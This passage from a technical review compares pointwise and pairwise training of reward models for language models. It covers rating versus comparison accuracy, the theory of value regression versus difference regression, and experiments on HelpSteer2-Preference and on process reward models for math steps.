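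The researchers ran seven tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers for each. All workers on a task got the same questions, but the researchers randomly assigned them either to enter a number for every item or to pick the larger item in each pair. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes in both sets. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives a fuller account, with revised figures.

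| Task | Error, comparing | Error, rating | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
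| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no true answers, so "error" there means how often workers contradicted each other. Comparing had lower error than scoring in six of the seven tasks, although several gaps were only two to four points.

A lower error per judgment doesn't settle the matter, since each comparison still yields only one bit. Shah and colleagues therefore modeled both kinds of judgment. Each of $M$ items has a true quality. A rating is that quality plus normally distributed noise with variance $v_r$. In a comparison, the worker perceives the difference between two qualities plus normal noise with variance $v_c$, and reports only which item seemed better. This is Thurstone's model, the close relative of Bradley-Terry. With $n$ judgments spread evenly over the items or the pairs, the best achievable worst-case squared error per item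 is

$$\text{rating: } \; v_r\,\frac{M}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparing: between } \; a\,v_c\,\frac{M}{n} \; \text{ and } \; b\,v_c\,\frac{M}{n}$$

The factors $a$ and $b$ depend on the range of the qualities relative to the comparison noise, but not on $M$ or $n$. Comparing is better when $b\,v_c < v_r$, and rating is better when $a\,v_c > v_r$. Adding items or judgments does not change which method is better, so Shah and colleagues advise trying both on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

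The theorem is little help in locating the threshold, because in the 2014 version $b$ is never below 80, and it is about 10,000 when the qualities range from −1 to 1 and $v_c$ is 1. A standard large-sample calculation is more informative. It shows that for closely matched items, the error from comparing is about $0.79\,v_c M/n$, so comparing is more accurate than rating when $v_c$ is less than about 1.27 times $v_r$. If a worker silently rated both items and subtracted, $v_c$ would be twice $v_r$, and rating would be more accurate. Comparing is therefore better only if people perceive a difference more precisely than they could calculate it from two separate ratings.

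When Shah and colleagues estimated the true values from the answers of five workers at a time, the error tracked how noisy each method's answers were. For city distances, the squared error was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from ratings. For piano notes, it was 0.444 from comparisons and 0.508 from ratings. For spelling mistakes, where the two methods had been almost equally noisy, ratings had a slightly lower error, at 0.350 against 0.358 for comparisons.

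Graders can also be systematically biased. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that ratings are distorted in a way that preserves their order. In its example, an item with a true value of $r$ between 0 and 1 gets an average rating of $r^2$, so the gap between items worth 0.1 and 0.2 shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03. Learning from comparisons has the better guarantee when the ratings are extremely distorted. It has no provable advantage if the comparisons are equally biased and noisy, so any advantage comes from how people judge rather than from the format itself.

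A coarse rating scale has drawbacks even without noise or bias. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) proves that a moderate number of ratings places every item roughly where it belongs, but that separating close neighbors takes far more. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) accordingly suggests using thumbs-up ratings to sort items roughly, then comparisons to order the leading candidates. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) identify only one published study that favors ratings, and propose using both ratings and comparisons. Their model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score it learns along with the others. For a fixed budget, combining the two kinds of data beat using either alone when the order of the top items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items.

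### Fitting rewards or fitting differences

Developers often already have numerical rewards, such as human ratings, scores from an automatic checker, or success rates from a search over solutions. Some still turn these numbers into pairwise comparisons before training. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines when this helps.

They consider $P$ prompts with $K$ sampled answers each, $N = PK$ answers in all. Every answer $y_{ij}$ to prompt $x_i$ comes with a reward $r_{ij}$, equal to its true reward plus noise with variance at most $v$. Value regression, their pointwise method, chooses the scoring function $f$ that minimizes the average of

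$$\big(f(x_i, y_{ij}) - r_{ij}\big)^2$$

Value difference regression, their pairwise method, takes two answers to the same prompt at a time and minimizes the average of

$$\Big(\big[f(x_i, y_{ij}) - f(x_i, y_{ik})\big] - \big[r_{ij} - r_{ik}\big]\Big)^2$$

The loss for difference regression can be computed without going through all the pairs. Subtracting each prompt's average error from its answers' errors, then squaring, gives the same loss up to a constant factor. Difference regression is therefore ordinary regression with each prompt's average removed, and both methods use the same observations.

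The theory rests on one assumption about the true reward:

$$r^*(x, y) = f^*(x, y) + b^*(x)$$

The model must be able to represent the function $f^*$, but the baseline $b^*$ can be any function of the prompt alone. For example, a grader who marks every answer to a hard question two points lower adds such a baseline. This doesn't change which answer is best, and it cancels when the scores of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted, as constants do in the Bradley-Terry loss.

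Lee and colleagues judge a model by its regret, the average shortfall in true reward when it picks its highest-scoring answer instead of the best one. Regret depends only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt, so they first bound the squared error that remains after subtracting each prompt's average error. The regret is at most $2\sqrt{C-1}$ times the square root of that bound. The coverage coefficient $C$ is large when the data rarely include an answer that the model might later pick.

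### A baseline that reverses the order

Suppose first that the model chooses from a finite list of candidate functions. Leaving out constant factors in the terms that shrink with data, the bounds are

$$\text{value regression: } \; 2\varepsilon + \left(\frac{F^2 + FR}{P} + \frac{v}{N}\right)\ell$$

$$\text{difference regression: } \; \left(\frac{F^2}{P} + \frac{v + FR}{N}\right)\ell$$

Here $F$ is the largest score any candidate gives, $R$ is the largest possible reward, and $\ell$ grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The misspecification $\varepsilon$ is the best candidate's squared error in matching the rewards, including their baseline. This error remains in the first bound however much data there is, but does not appear in the second.

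Differencing also divides the term $FR$ by the total number of answers instead of the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts and ten answers to each, that term becomes ten times smaller. This gain may matter in practice, because the reward range $R$ can be much larger than $F$ if the baselines vary a lot. Both bounds keep the term $F^2/P$, because more answers to old prompts provide little information about new prompts.

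An upper bound can be loose, so a term in it doesn't prove that a method fails. Lee and colleagues therefore construct a case in which value regression fails. The case has two equally common prompts with the same two possible answers. Answer A is better by 0.125 on both prompts, but the first prompt has a baseline of 0.75 and the second has a baseline of 0. The data contain mostly answer B for the first prompt and mostly answer A for the second.

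| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on prompt 1 | 0.875 (25% of its samples) | 0.750 (75%) |
| Reward on prompt 2 | 0.125 (75%) | 0.000 (25%) |
| Average reward in the data | 0.3125 | 0.5625 |

Answer B has the higher average only because it appears mostly where rewards are high, an instance of Simpson's paradox. The model has two candidates: one scores the answers 0.125 and 0, in the right order with the right gap, and the other uses the averages in the last row. The averages fit the rewards better, with a squared error of 0.105 against 0.281, so value regression selects them and picks the worse answer every time. With 100 prompts in the data, the chance that it avoids this mistake is below 0.02%, and that chance shrinks with more data. Difference regression selects the right candidate as soon as one prompt in the data has both answers.

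The example is extreme because neither candidate depends on the prompt. A model that could represent the baseline of 0.75 would fit every reward exactly and choose answer A. A large network takes the prompt as input and may learn much of the baseline, which would make $\varepsilon$ small. A scalar head on a frozen backbone is less able to learn it.

### Linear scores and their geometry

That frozen-backbone case is the second one Lee and colleagues analyze. The score is now a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as the entries of a hidden state. If the data include enough prompts, and again without constant and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

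$$\text{value regression: } \; \varepsilon + (\text{further misfit terms}) + \frac{v\,d}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha^2 d}{N^2}$$

$$\text{difference regression: } \; \frac{v\,d_w}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_w^2\, d_w}{N^2}$$

The number of independent directions in which features vary among answers to the same prompt is $d_w$, which is at most $d$. The constant $\alpha$ measures how much larger the most extreme feature vector is than a typical one, after rescaling so that all directions vary equally. The constant $\alpha_w$ is the same measure for feature differences between answers to the same prompt.

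Differencing again removes every term due to the baseline. Without misspecification, there is nothing to remove, and differencing may lose information. In that case, Lee and colleagues tighten the noise term of value regression to $v\,d_e/N$, where $d_e$ counts each direction only by the share of its variation that lies within prompts. Since $d_e$ is never larger than $d_w$, the noise term of value regression is no larger than that of differencing. Value regression can learn a weight from reward differences between prompts as well as within them. Differencing thus reduces bias, the error that more data would not remove, but may increase variance, the error due to random sampling.

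Lee and colleagues give two small examples to show that $\alpha$ and $\alpha_w$ can differ in either direction.

In the first, every prompt is the same and there are two possible answers. The common answer has a single feature equal to 1. The rare answer, which turns up with probability $p$, has a feature equal to 2. With weight $w$, the scores are $w$ and $2w$, so the gap between the answers is also $w$. Value regression learns $w$ from every answer, including the common ones. Difference regression learns nothing from two common answers, because their difference is zero whatever $w$ may be. It has to wait for a prompt with both kinds. The constants are

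$$\alpha = \frac{2}{\sqrt{1+3p}}, \qquad \alpha_w = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)}}$$

so $\alpha_w$ grows without limit as the second answer becomes rarer, while $\alpha$ stays below 2.

The second example has two features. The first belongs to the prompt, and is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The second belongs to the answer, and is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Only the second can affect the ranking. Value regression still has to estimate a weight for the rare prompt feature, whereas in difference regression that feature cancels. Now

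$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{1+p}{2p}}, \qquad \alpha_w = \sqrt{2}$$

and $\alpha$ is the constant that grows without limit. With $p$ = 0.01, the two examples compare as follows.

| Example | $\alpha^2$ | $\alpha_w^2$ | $d_e$ | $d_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare answer | 3.9 | 50.5 | 0.0096 | 1 |
| Rare prompt feature | 50.5 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |

The two examples are not equally strong, as the last two columns of numbers show, although they look symmetrical in the first two. In the rare-answer case, the main noise term is about 100 times smaller for value regression. In the rare-feature case, the main noise terms are equal, and differencing reduces only the term divided by $N^2$, which soon becomes negligible as $N$ grows. That term is also part of an upper bound, not a measured error.

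The rare-answer case depends on its own strong assumption that an answer with twice the feature deserves exactly twice the score. If the model added a free constant to every score, the common answers alone could not determine $w$, and value regression would lose its advantage.

### The crossover in simulation

To see both effects at once, Lee and colleagues simulated prompts with eight possible answers, arranged like the corners of a cube. The true reward depends on the prompt and on which of two opposite faces the answer lies on. For each prompt, the sampler favors one face and draws from the other with an adjustable probability. The size of the prompt-only baseline is also adjustable, on a scale where the useful part of the reward has a typical size of 1. They trained each model on 200 prompts with eight sampled answers each. The table gives the regret of value regression minus that of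 difference regression, so a positive number means differencing did better.

| Size of the baseline | Chance of the other face: 0 | Chance 0.02 | Chance 0.10 | Chance 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8390 | −0.0040 | −0.0007 | −0.0001 |
| 0.25 | −0.8330 | +0.0014 | +0.0033 | +0.0000 |
| 0.5 | −0.8154 | +0.0188 | +0.0157 | +0.0002 |
| 1 | −0.7472 | +0.0813 | +0.0592 | +0.0012 |
| 2 | −0.5686 | +0.2485 | +0.1978 | +0.0045 |

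At a chance of 0.02, only about 30 of the 200 prompts have answers from both faces. Without a baseline, value regression does better there by 0.0040, and it was ahead in all eight generated versions of the problem. With a baseline half the size of the useful signal, differencing leads by 0.0188, with a 95% interval of ±0.0050. When the sampler draws from both faces equally often, the baseline no longer favors either face and causes little error in value regression.

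As long as the data contained some comparisons between the faces, differencing was at most 0.004 worse than not differencing in these tests, and up to 0.25 better. If the sampler never draws from the second face, the differences contain no information about the gap that matters, and difference regression fails badly.

Varied answers prevent this failure only if they vary in what the reward depends on. In another run, the researchers left the sampler at 0.02 but made the true reward depend on a different side of the cube, which varied freely within every prompt. Both methods then had a regret of only 0.0003. For reward models, this implies that many answers of different lengths and styles are of little use to a pairwise loss if they are all equally correct.

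Developers rarely know how large the baseline is, so Lee and colleagues also trained on a weighted mix of the two losses. They chose the weight by measuring the difference loss on held-out prompts. For every positive sampling rate they tried, the mix came close to the better of the two methods. It did worse at a rate of zero because the difference loss used to choose the weight can't detect a quality that never varies within a prompt.

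### Tests on language models

For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues had the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from seven public datasets on chat, mathematics, programming and summarization. They represented each answer by the average of its final-layer hidden states, a vector of 3,072 numbers, and left the backbone frozen. Three existing reward models supplied the numerical rewards. They then used each method to fit a linear scorer to the same labeled answers from 800 prompts, and used each scorer to pick one of the 1,000 answers to each of the other 200 prompts. They varied the number of labeled answers per prompt from 2 to 512, and repeated the experiment with five random splits.

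With 64 or more labeled answers per prompt, difference regression had reliably lower regret for all three reward models. At 512 answers, it reduced regret by 9.7% with rewards from Skywork's Llama-based model, 13.0% with its Qwen-based model, and 24.0% with ArmoRM. Both methods used the same backbone, answers and rewards, so these gaps come from the loss and the regularization strength, which the researchers tuned separately for each method.

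Differencing needs many answers per prompt partly because removing a prompt's average uses up one observation per prompt, which makes the noise term $v\,d_w/(P(K-1))$. This is double the value in the earlier formula with two answers per prompt, but less than 2% higher with 64. Ordinary preference data is at the unfavorable end of this range, usually with two answers per prompt. Even InstructGPT's labelers ranked no more than nine.

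The source of the rewards may also have favored differencing. Pairwise training leaves an arbitrary baseline in a reward model's scores, and differencing removes it. Ratings from careful people might contain less of this baseline. The experiment did not isolate how much of the gain came from removing baselines.

The last test used reward models to guide a tree search, in which a language model proposes several next steps in a solution and the search pursues the most promising ones. The data came from 1,000 problems from American mathematics competitions. An earlier search had estimated how often each step led to a correct answer. Value regression fitted those estimates, while the pairwise method turned them into preferences and applied a logistic loss, as an earlier system, rStar-Math, had done. The backbone was again frozen. With a linear head, the pairwise method solved 16% of the test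 problems and value regression solved 15%. With a small neural network as the head, the pairwise method solved 13% and value regression 10%.

These differences are weak evidence. Each method had one search run on 100 test problems, so the differences amount to one problem and three problems. Even if the two neural heads had disagreed on only those three, all three would favor the same head by chance one time in four. The pairwise method also differed from the one in the theory, because it discarded the size of the difference within each pair.

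### From numerical rewards to preference labels

The theorems cover squared losses and numerical rewards, so difference regression learns by how much one answer beat another. Most reward models are trained on preference pairs, which record only which answer won. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley-Terry model with its logistic loss.

The baseline still cancels, but the variance is harder to predict. Squared loss pulls a predicted gap toward the measured one, whether that gap is too large or too small. Logistic loss always pushes the margin wider, but less strongly as the margin grows, so the number of useful observations in a dataset depends on the margins.

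Pointwise training on preference data splits each pair into two separately labeled answers, so the labels average one half on every prompt, however good the answers are. A model that scores good answers highly whatever the prompt can't match those averages, so its error has a part that depends on the prompt. This part is much like $b^*(x)$, except that it reflects the quality of the competing answer instead of the grader's severity. That similarity is a reason to expect differencing to help with preference labels as well, but the theorems don't cover this case.

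Lee and colleagues also leave the question of whether real rewards fit the assumption of a prompt-only baseline to later work. A grader who favors long answers adds an error that varies from answer to answer, so subtracting one answer's reward from another's does not remove it. Lee and colleagues prove that when errors can depend on the answer, the worst-case expected regret of any learning method, pointwise or pairwise, is at least proportional to $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, however much data the method has.

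## Experiments that change only the loss

An experiment that measures the effect of the loss should keep the backbone, output layer, prompts and answers the same. The labels are harder to keep the same because a pointwise loss needs a label for every answer, while a pairwise loss needs a verdict on every pair. Two training runs on the same answers may therefore learn from different human judgments. Some researchers collect both kinds of judgment. Others collect one kind and convert it, by splitting preference pairs into separate labels or grouping separately labeled items into pairs.

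### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both ratings and pairwise preferences for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, which has about 10,000 prompts with two answers each. Annotators first rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie.

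Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts for each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three verdicts differed widely, and the 22% on which the average rounded to no preference. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

The ratings and the preferences contained much the same information, since the strength of a preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. But annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating, so the preferences recorded some differences that a five-point scale was too coarse to show.

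Every model started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, and had a linear head at the last token. The best pointwise model minimized the squared error between its score and the helpfulness rating, which runs from 0 to 4. For the pairwise models, the researchers tried the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and two versions that use the strength of the preference, $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3:

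$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(s_c - s_r - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\,\log\sigma(s_c - s_r)$$

Meta used the margin version for Llama 2. This version can heavily penalize a pair the model already orders correctly. If annotators called an answer much better and the model scores it 1 higher, the margin loss is 2.13, which is more than the ordinary loss of 1.31 for a pair the model gets wrong by 1. The scaled loss for the same correctly ordered pair is 0.94. Scaling has the same effect as including each strong preference in the dataset three times and each slight one once.

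The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench. The overall score is the average of four categories. The table omits one of them, ordinary chat, where every model scored between 97 and 99.

| Training | Overall | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
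| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression, then margin | 93.0 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then scaled | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Regression beat the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss by 1.5 points overall, but the scaled version by only 0.3. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two approaches matters little, provided that the loss uses all the information in the labels. The ordinary loss ignores how strong each preference is, so part of its disadvantage comes from having less information. It also wasn't worse in every category: the ordinary Bradley-Terry model was 2.1 points better than regression on reasoning and 4.1 points worse on safety.

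The runs differed in more than the loss. The researchers trained the regression models for two passes over the ratings, but the pairwise models for only one pass over the preferences, because a second pass caused overfitting. They chose a learning rate separately for each run. The pairwise data also left out pairs without a clear winner. The researchers tested up to four checkpoints of each run on RewardBench and reported the best score, so they used the same benchmark to select the models and to evaluate them.

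The researchers found that 42 of the dataset's prompts shared a run of seven words with RewardBench prompts. When they removed those prompts and retrained the best combined model, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. The drop could have come from removing the overlap or from ordinary variation between runs, but it was larger than the gap between regression and scaled Bradley-Terry, so that gap may be too small to interpret. Cleaning the labels mattered about as much as the choice of loss. The score fell to 92.7 when the researchers kept the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, and to 92.3 when they also used every annotation instead of the three most similar.

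### What the combined model gained

The best result came from training with regression first and then with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. A method called ExPO, which moves the weights further in the direction the second stage had changed them, then raised the score from 93.7 to 94.1.

The second stage changed both the loss and the labels, so Wang and colleagues reran it with preferences derived from the old ratings. That model scored 92.9, no better than the regression model it started from, which scored 93.0. The gain therefore came from the extra human judgments. Training with the pairwise loss on the original ratings alone added nothing measurable, at least for a model that had already learned those ratings by regression.

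The order of the stages also mattered. Regression after scaled Bradley-Terry training reached only 92.2, less than regression alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the range of the scores. Their Bradley-Terry scores ran from about −35 to 5, but the ratings ran only from 0 to 4, so the second stage began with large errors unrelated to the ranking. A developer training in this order could first shift and rescale the scores to match the range of the ratings, which would preserve the ranking.

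The same three pairwise losses made even less difference in direct preference optimization, where the score comes from the language model's own probabilities. Wang and colleagues trained a model with each loss and tested the models on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. An AI judge compared each model's answers with those of a reference model. The win rates were 52.8% for the ordinary loss, 52.6% for the margin version and 52.9% for the scaled version, each with an uncertainty of about three points.

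### Splitting each pair into two labels

Converting preference pairs into labels for individual answers lets researchers compare pairwise and pointwise losses on the same human judgments. Sun and colleagues trained one model on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. For another, they labeled each winner 1 and each loser 0, trained an ordinary classifier on the separate answers, and used its logit as the score.

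The justification for this is a criterion called order consistency. A score is order-consistent if it ranks any two answers the same way as the true score does. Any increasing function of the true score is order-consistent, and this is enough for best-of-N selection because the highest-scoring answer stays the same. It is not quite enough for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because doubling every score leaves the order unchanged but halves the relative weight of the penalty.

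Labels that record only wins and losses can teach a classifier the right order if the opponents for every answer to a prompt come from the same pool. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer's chance of winning then rises with its true score, so a classifier that estimates this chance correctly also ranks the answers correctly. With unlimited data, the pairwise and pointwise losses would produce the same order within each prompt. The orders can differ between prompts, because a mediocre answer wins often if the other answers to its prompt are bad.

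Sun and colleagues also prove that a model reproducing the annotators' verdicts must be close to the true order, but the guarantee is weak. For one choice of the theorem's constants, the guaranteed match with the true order is at most 70% of pairs, even for a model that agrees with 99.5% of the verdicts. The theorem also requires more than 85% agreement with the annotators on new comparisons, which no model can reach if more than 15% of the verdicts are random mistakes, because it cannot predict them.

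Their convergence theorem for Bradley-Terry networks doesn't settle the choice of loss either. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error bound shrinks with the number of comparisons $n$ as

$$n^{-k/(k+d)}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the embedding, the fixed vector that represents a prompt and answer. The constant $k$ is larger when the true score is smoother and when lopsided comparisons are rarer. If $d$ is 2,000 and $k$ is 4, then 40,000 comparisons reduce this factor by only about 2%. For embeddings of realistic size, the theorem therefore doesn't predict how good the score will be. Sun and colleagues give no corresponding rate for the classifier.

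### Twelve thousand small training runs

The experiments are more informative than the theorems. Six language models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, generated answers to about 42,000 training prompts from each of two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Gemma 2B, a small language model, turned each prompt and answer into a fixed embedding. Each run trained only a three-layer neural network or a set of decision trees on these embeddings. A run took less than half an hour on one processor core, which made it practical to do more than 12,000 runs.

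Existing reward models simulated the annotators. For two answers whose true scores differed by $\Delta$, the simulated annotator picked the better one with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The researchers varied $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10, which reduced the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%. To test a trained model, they had it choose the best of 500 answers to each of about 2,300 new prompts and judged its choices by the simulated annotator's true scores. They repeated each setting with five random seeds.

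Sun and colleagues isolate the effect of the loss by comparing two neural networks of the same shape, one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and the other as a classifier. With 40,000 labeled pairs and $\beta$ = 1, the classifier generally chose better answers, and it also did better with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 pairs. The Bradley-Terry network did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but its performance fell more than the classifier's as errors became more common. Classifiers also did better overall on two further datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Sun and colleagues plot these results for each language model but don't calculate an average gap.

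Their third method, a classifier built from decision trees with LightGBM, also did well, but it changes the type of model along with the loss. Sun and colleagues didn't train trees with a Bradley-Terry loss, arguing that the loss requires a neural network that scores both answers. Search engineers have long trained such trees with pairwise losses, so the comparison was possible. Without it, the results for trees can't be attributed to the pointwise loss.

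Even the comparison between the two neural networks may be unfair, because Sun and colleagues used one default configuration for both losses and didn't tune it. At the same margin, the pointwise loss keeps a larger slope on pairs that the model already orders correctly, so the same learning rate and number of steps can leave the two networks at different stages of training. Tuning the two separately might shrink or widen the gap.

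The simulated labels fitted the Bradley-Terry assumption perfectly, because $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is a Bradley-Terry model with every true score multiplied by $\beta$. A failure of that assumption therefore cannot explain why the classifier did better. A loss based on the correct statistical model can evidently still be the worse choice when the labels are limited and noisy and the network only has to pick good answers.

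The simulated annotators erred at random, mostly on close calls. Real annotators also make systematic errors, because many of them prefer longer or more confident answers. Neither loss can average away an error that most annotators share, so the classifier's advantage with noisy labels may be smaller on human data.

### How the choice of pairs changes the noise

The number of wrong labels depends on which answers the annotator compares. Sun and colleagues calculate that if the true scores of the answers to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an annotator with $\beta$ = 1 judges about 67% of random pairs correctly. If the standard deviation is 2, the figure rises to 78%. More varied answers thus have the same effect on label accuracy as a more careful annotator.

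To test this, the researchers ranked ten answers to each prompt by true score. They built one training set by pairing the two middle answers and another by pairing the best with the worst. Reward models trained on the middle answers were often of little use for selection. Comparing answers to different prompts instead improved the results substantially, whichever loss they used. Mixing prompts was much less necessary with the best and worst answers.

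Random pairs were closer to the difficult case, with an average gap in true score similar to that of the middle-ranked pairs. Classifiers therefore usually won partly because the training pairs were similar in quality and had many wrong labels. A dataset of clearly different answers would have fewer wrong labels and might fall in the range where the Bradley-Terry loss was better.

The data also contained only about one pair per prompt, which is the least favorable number for taking differences in Lee and colleagues' theory. Each prompt contributed one winner and one loser, so the labels contained no grader bias for differencing to remove. These conditions are common in preference data, but the theory predicts the largest benefit from a pairwise loss under other conditions.

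### Correct and incorrect steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Developers usually train one with pointwise cross-entropy on steps labeled correct or incorrect. Each label describes the step itself, not whether it was preferred to an alternative, so a pointwise loss is much better justified here than for preference pairs.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that it still works badly. In PRM800K, a dataset of math solutions with labeled steps, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. A single wrong step makes a solution fail, even if most of its other steps are fine. A model trained mostly on correct steps can learn to accept incorrect ones too often. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an existing process reward model, on PRMBench, a benchmark for finding faulty steps. It accepted 95.4% of the correct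 steps but also 69.3% of the incorrect ones.

They then fine-tuned this model twice on the same correct and incorrect steps, once with each loss. The false-positive rate, the share of incorrect steps that the model accepts, fell from 69.34% to 67.26% with the pointwise loss and to 61.75% with the pairwise loss. The pairwise model accepted 724 fewer of the roughly 13,100 incorrect steps than the pointwise model did.

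This is one of the closest comparisons available, since the starting model and the training steps were the same, but the false-positive rate alone doesn't show that the pairwise model distinguishes steps better. If training lowers every score by the same amount, which a pairwise loss permits, fewer incorrect steps pass a fixed threshold, but so do fewer correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues don't report the share of correct steps rejected in this comparison.

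They do give both error rates for a related set of runs. The false-negative rate is the share of correct steps that the model rejects.

| Training | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3% | 4.3% | 36.8% |
| Pairwise, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 34.1% |
| Pairwise with curriculum, 12,000 pairs | 60.6% | 7.2% | 33.9% |
| Pointwise, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% | 36.5% |
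| Pairwise with curriculum, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% | 29.9% |

The fall in the average suggests that pairwise training improved the model rather than just making it stricter, but it isn't conclusive, because moving the threshold of an unchanged model can also change the average. Plotting both error rates at every threshold would show whether the model improved. Agrawal and colleagues made this plot for the original model and for their complete method, PRISM, which performed better, but not for the two models that differed only in the loss.

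They also offer a proof that pairwise training accepts fewer incorrect steps at any given rate of accepting correct ones. The proof assumes that pairwise training raises the scores of correct steps and lowers those of incorrect steps by the same amount, relative to pointwise training. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion. It also fits poorly with the measurements, in which the model accepted fewer correct steps after pairwise tuning than before.

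### Two steps that share most of their content

Agrawal and colleagues explain the advantage of pairwise training with an example. Suppose one candidate step is correct and scores 0.85, while another sets up the same calculation but ends with an arithmetic mistake and scores 0.80. The order is already right, so a search that compares the two would continue from the correct step. The pointwise loss still penalizes the 0.80 heavily and pushes it toward zero. Because the two steps share most of their reasoning, this can also lower the model's score for the valid part.

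If the scores are probabilities computed from logits, the pointwise loss raises the correct step's logit with a slope of 0.15 and lowers the incorrect step's with a slope of 0.80. PRISM's pairwise loss uses the difference between the probabilities, and its slopes are about 0.06 and 0.08. A standard Bradley-Terry loss on the logits would give a slope of about 0.41 for each. PRISM's loss therefore changes this pair's logits much less than either alternative.

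The researchers trained only on pairs in which the original model scored the correct step at least 0.1 above the incorrect one. The gap in this example is 0.05, so it could not have been among the pairs in the table above. The threshold also excluded every pair that the model ordered wrongly. A Bradley-Terry loss ordinarily gives those pairs the most weight, but the researchers considered them too difficult to learn from reliably. The improvement therefore came from widening gaps that already had the right sign.

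If the explanation is right, a pointwise model should also reject more correct steps than a pairwise one, because pointwise training would suppress the reasoning that correct and incorrect steps share. The measurements don't support this. The pointwise model rejected 6.0% of correct steps, while the pairwise model rejected 7.1% when trained on the smaller dataset and 12.7% when trained on the larger one.

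On the larger dataset, the two losses gave false-positive rates of 67.0% and 47.1%, a gap of 20 points. The second run also used a curriculum, training first on pairs with large score gaps and then on closer ones. On the smaller dataset, the curriculum made a difference of only about half a point, so the loss probably accounts for much of the gap. A curriculum may help more when the pairs are harder, though.

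The researchers' method of enlarging the dataset may also have favored pairwise training. They took a later step from the same solution and used it as the incorrect alternative to the next step. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for instance, the final root would be incorrect if it came before the simplifications that lead to it. Pairwise training on this example teaches the model that the simplification should come first, whereas pointwise training teaches it to label a mathematically true statement incorrect, even though the same statement may be labeled correct in its proper place. A network that reads the preceding steps can learn the distinction, but doing so is harder with the pointwise loss.

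### Two pointwise losses and a ranking loss

"Pointwise" covers several losses, and they can perform quite differently. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models with cross-entropy, squared error and a ranking loss. Their main proposal was to read each solution backward as well as forward, but we can compare the losses using their forward-only models. These were all trained on Math-Shepherd, which has about 398,000 training solutions with automatically labeled steps.

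The ranking loss compares steps within one solution. If the solution has one correct step with score $s_c$ and one incorrect step with score $s_w$, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,s_w - s_c + 4}\right)$$

This is the margin version of the Bradley-Terry loss, with a margin of 4. When there are several correct steps, the loss also compares each one with the correct steps before it and favors higher scores for later steps. Neither pointwise loss includes this assumption about how scores should change over a solution.

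The researchers tested the models with best-of-N selection on two sets of math problems, using solutions generated by three other language models. They scored each solution by its worst step. The next table averages their results over the six combinations of problem set and generating model, with 8 to 128 candidate solutions per problem.

| Backbone | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Ranking loss |
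|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-Math, 1 billion parameters | 34.1% | 36.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 45.7% | 48.0% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | 45.5% | 48.5% | 47.0% |

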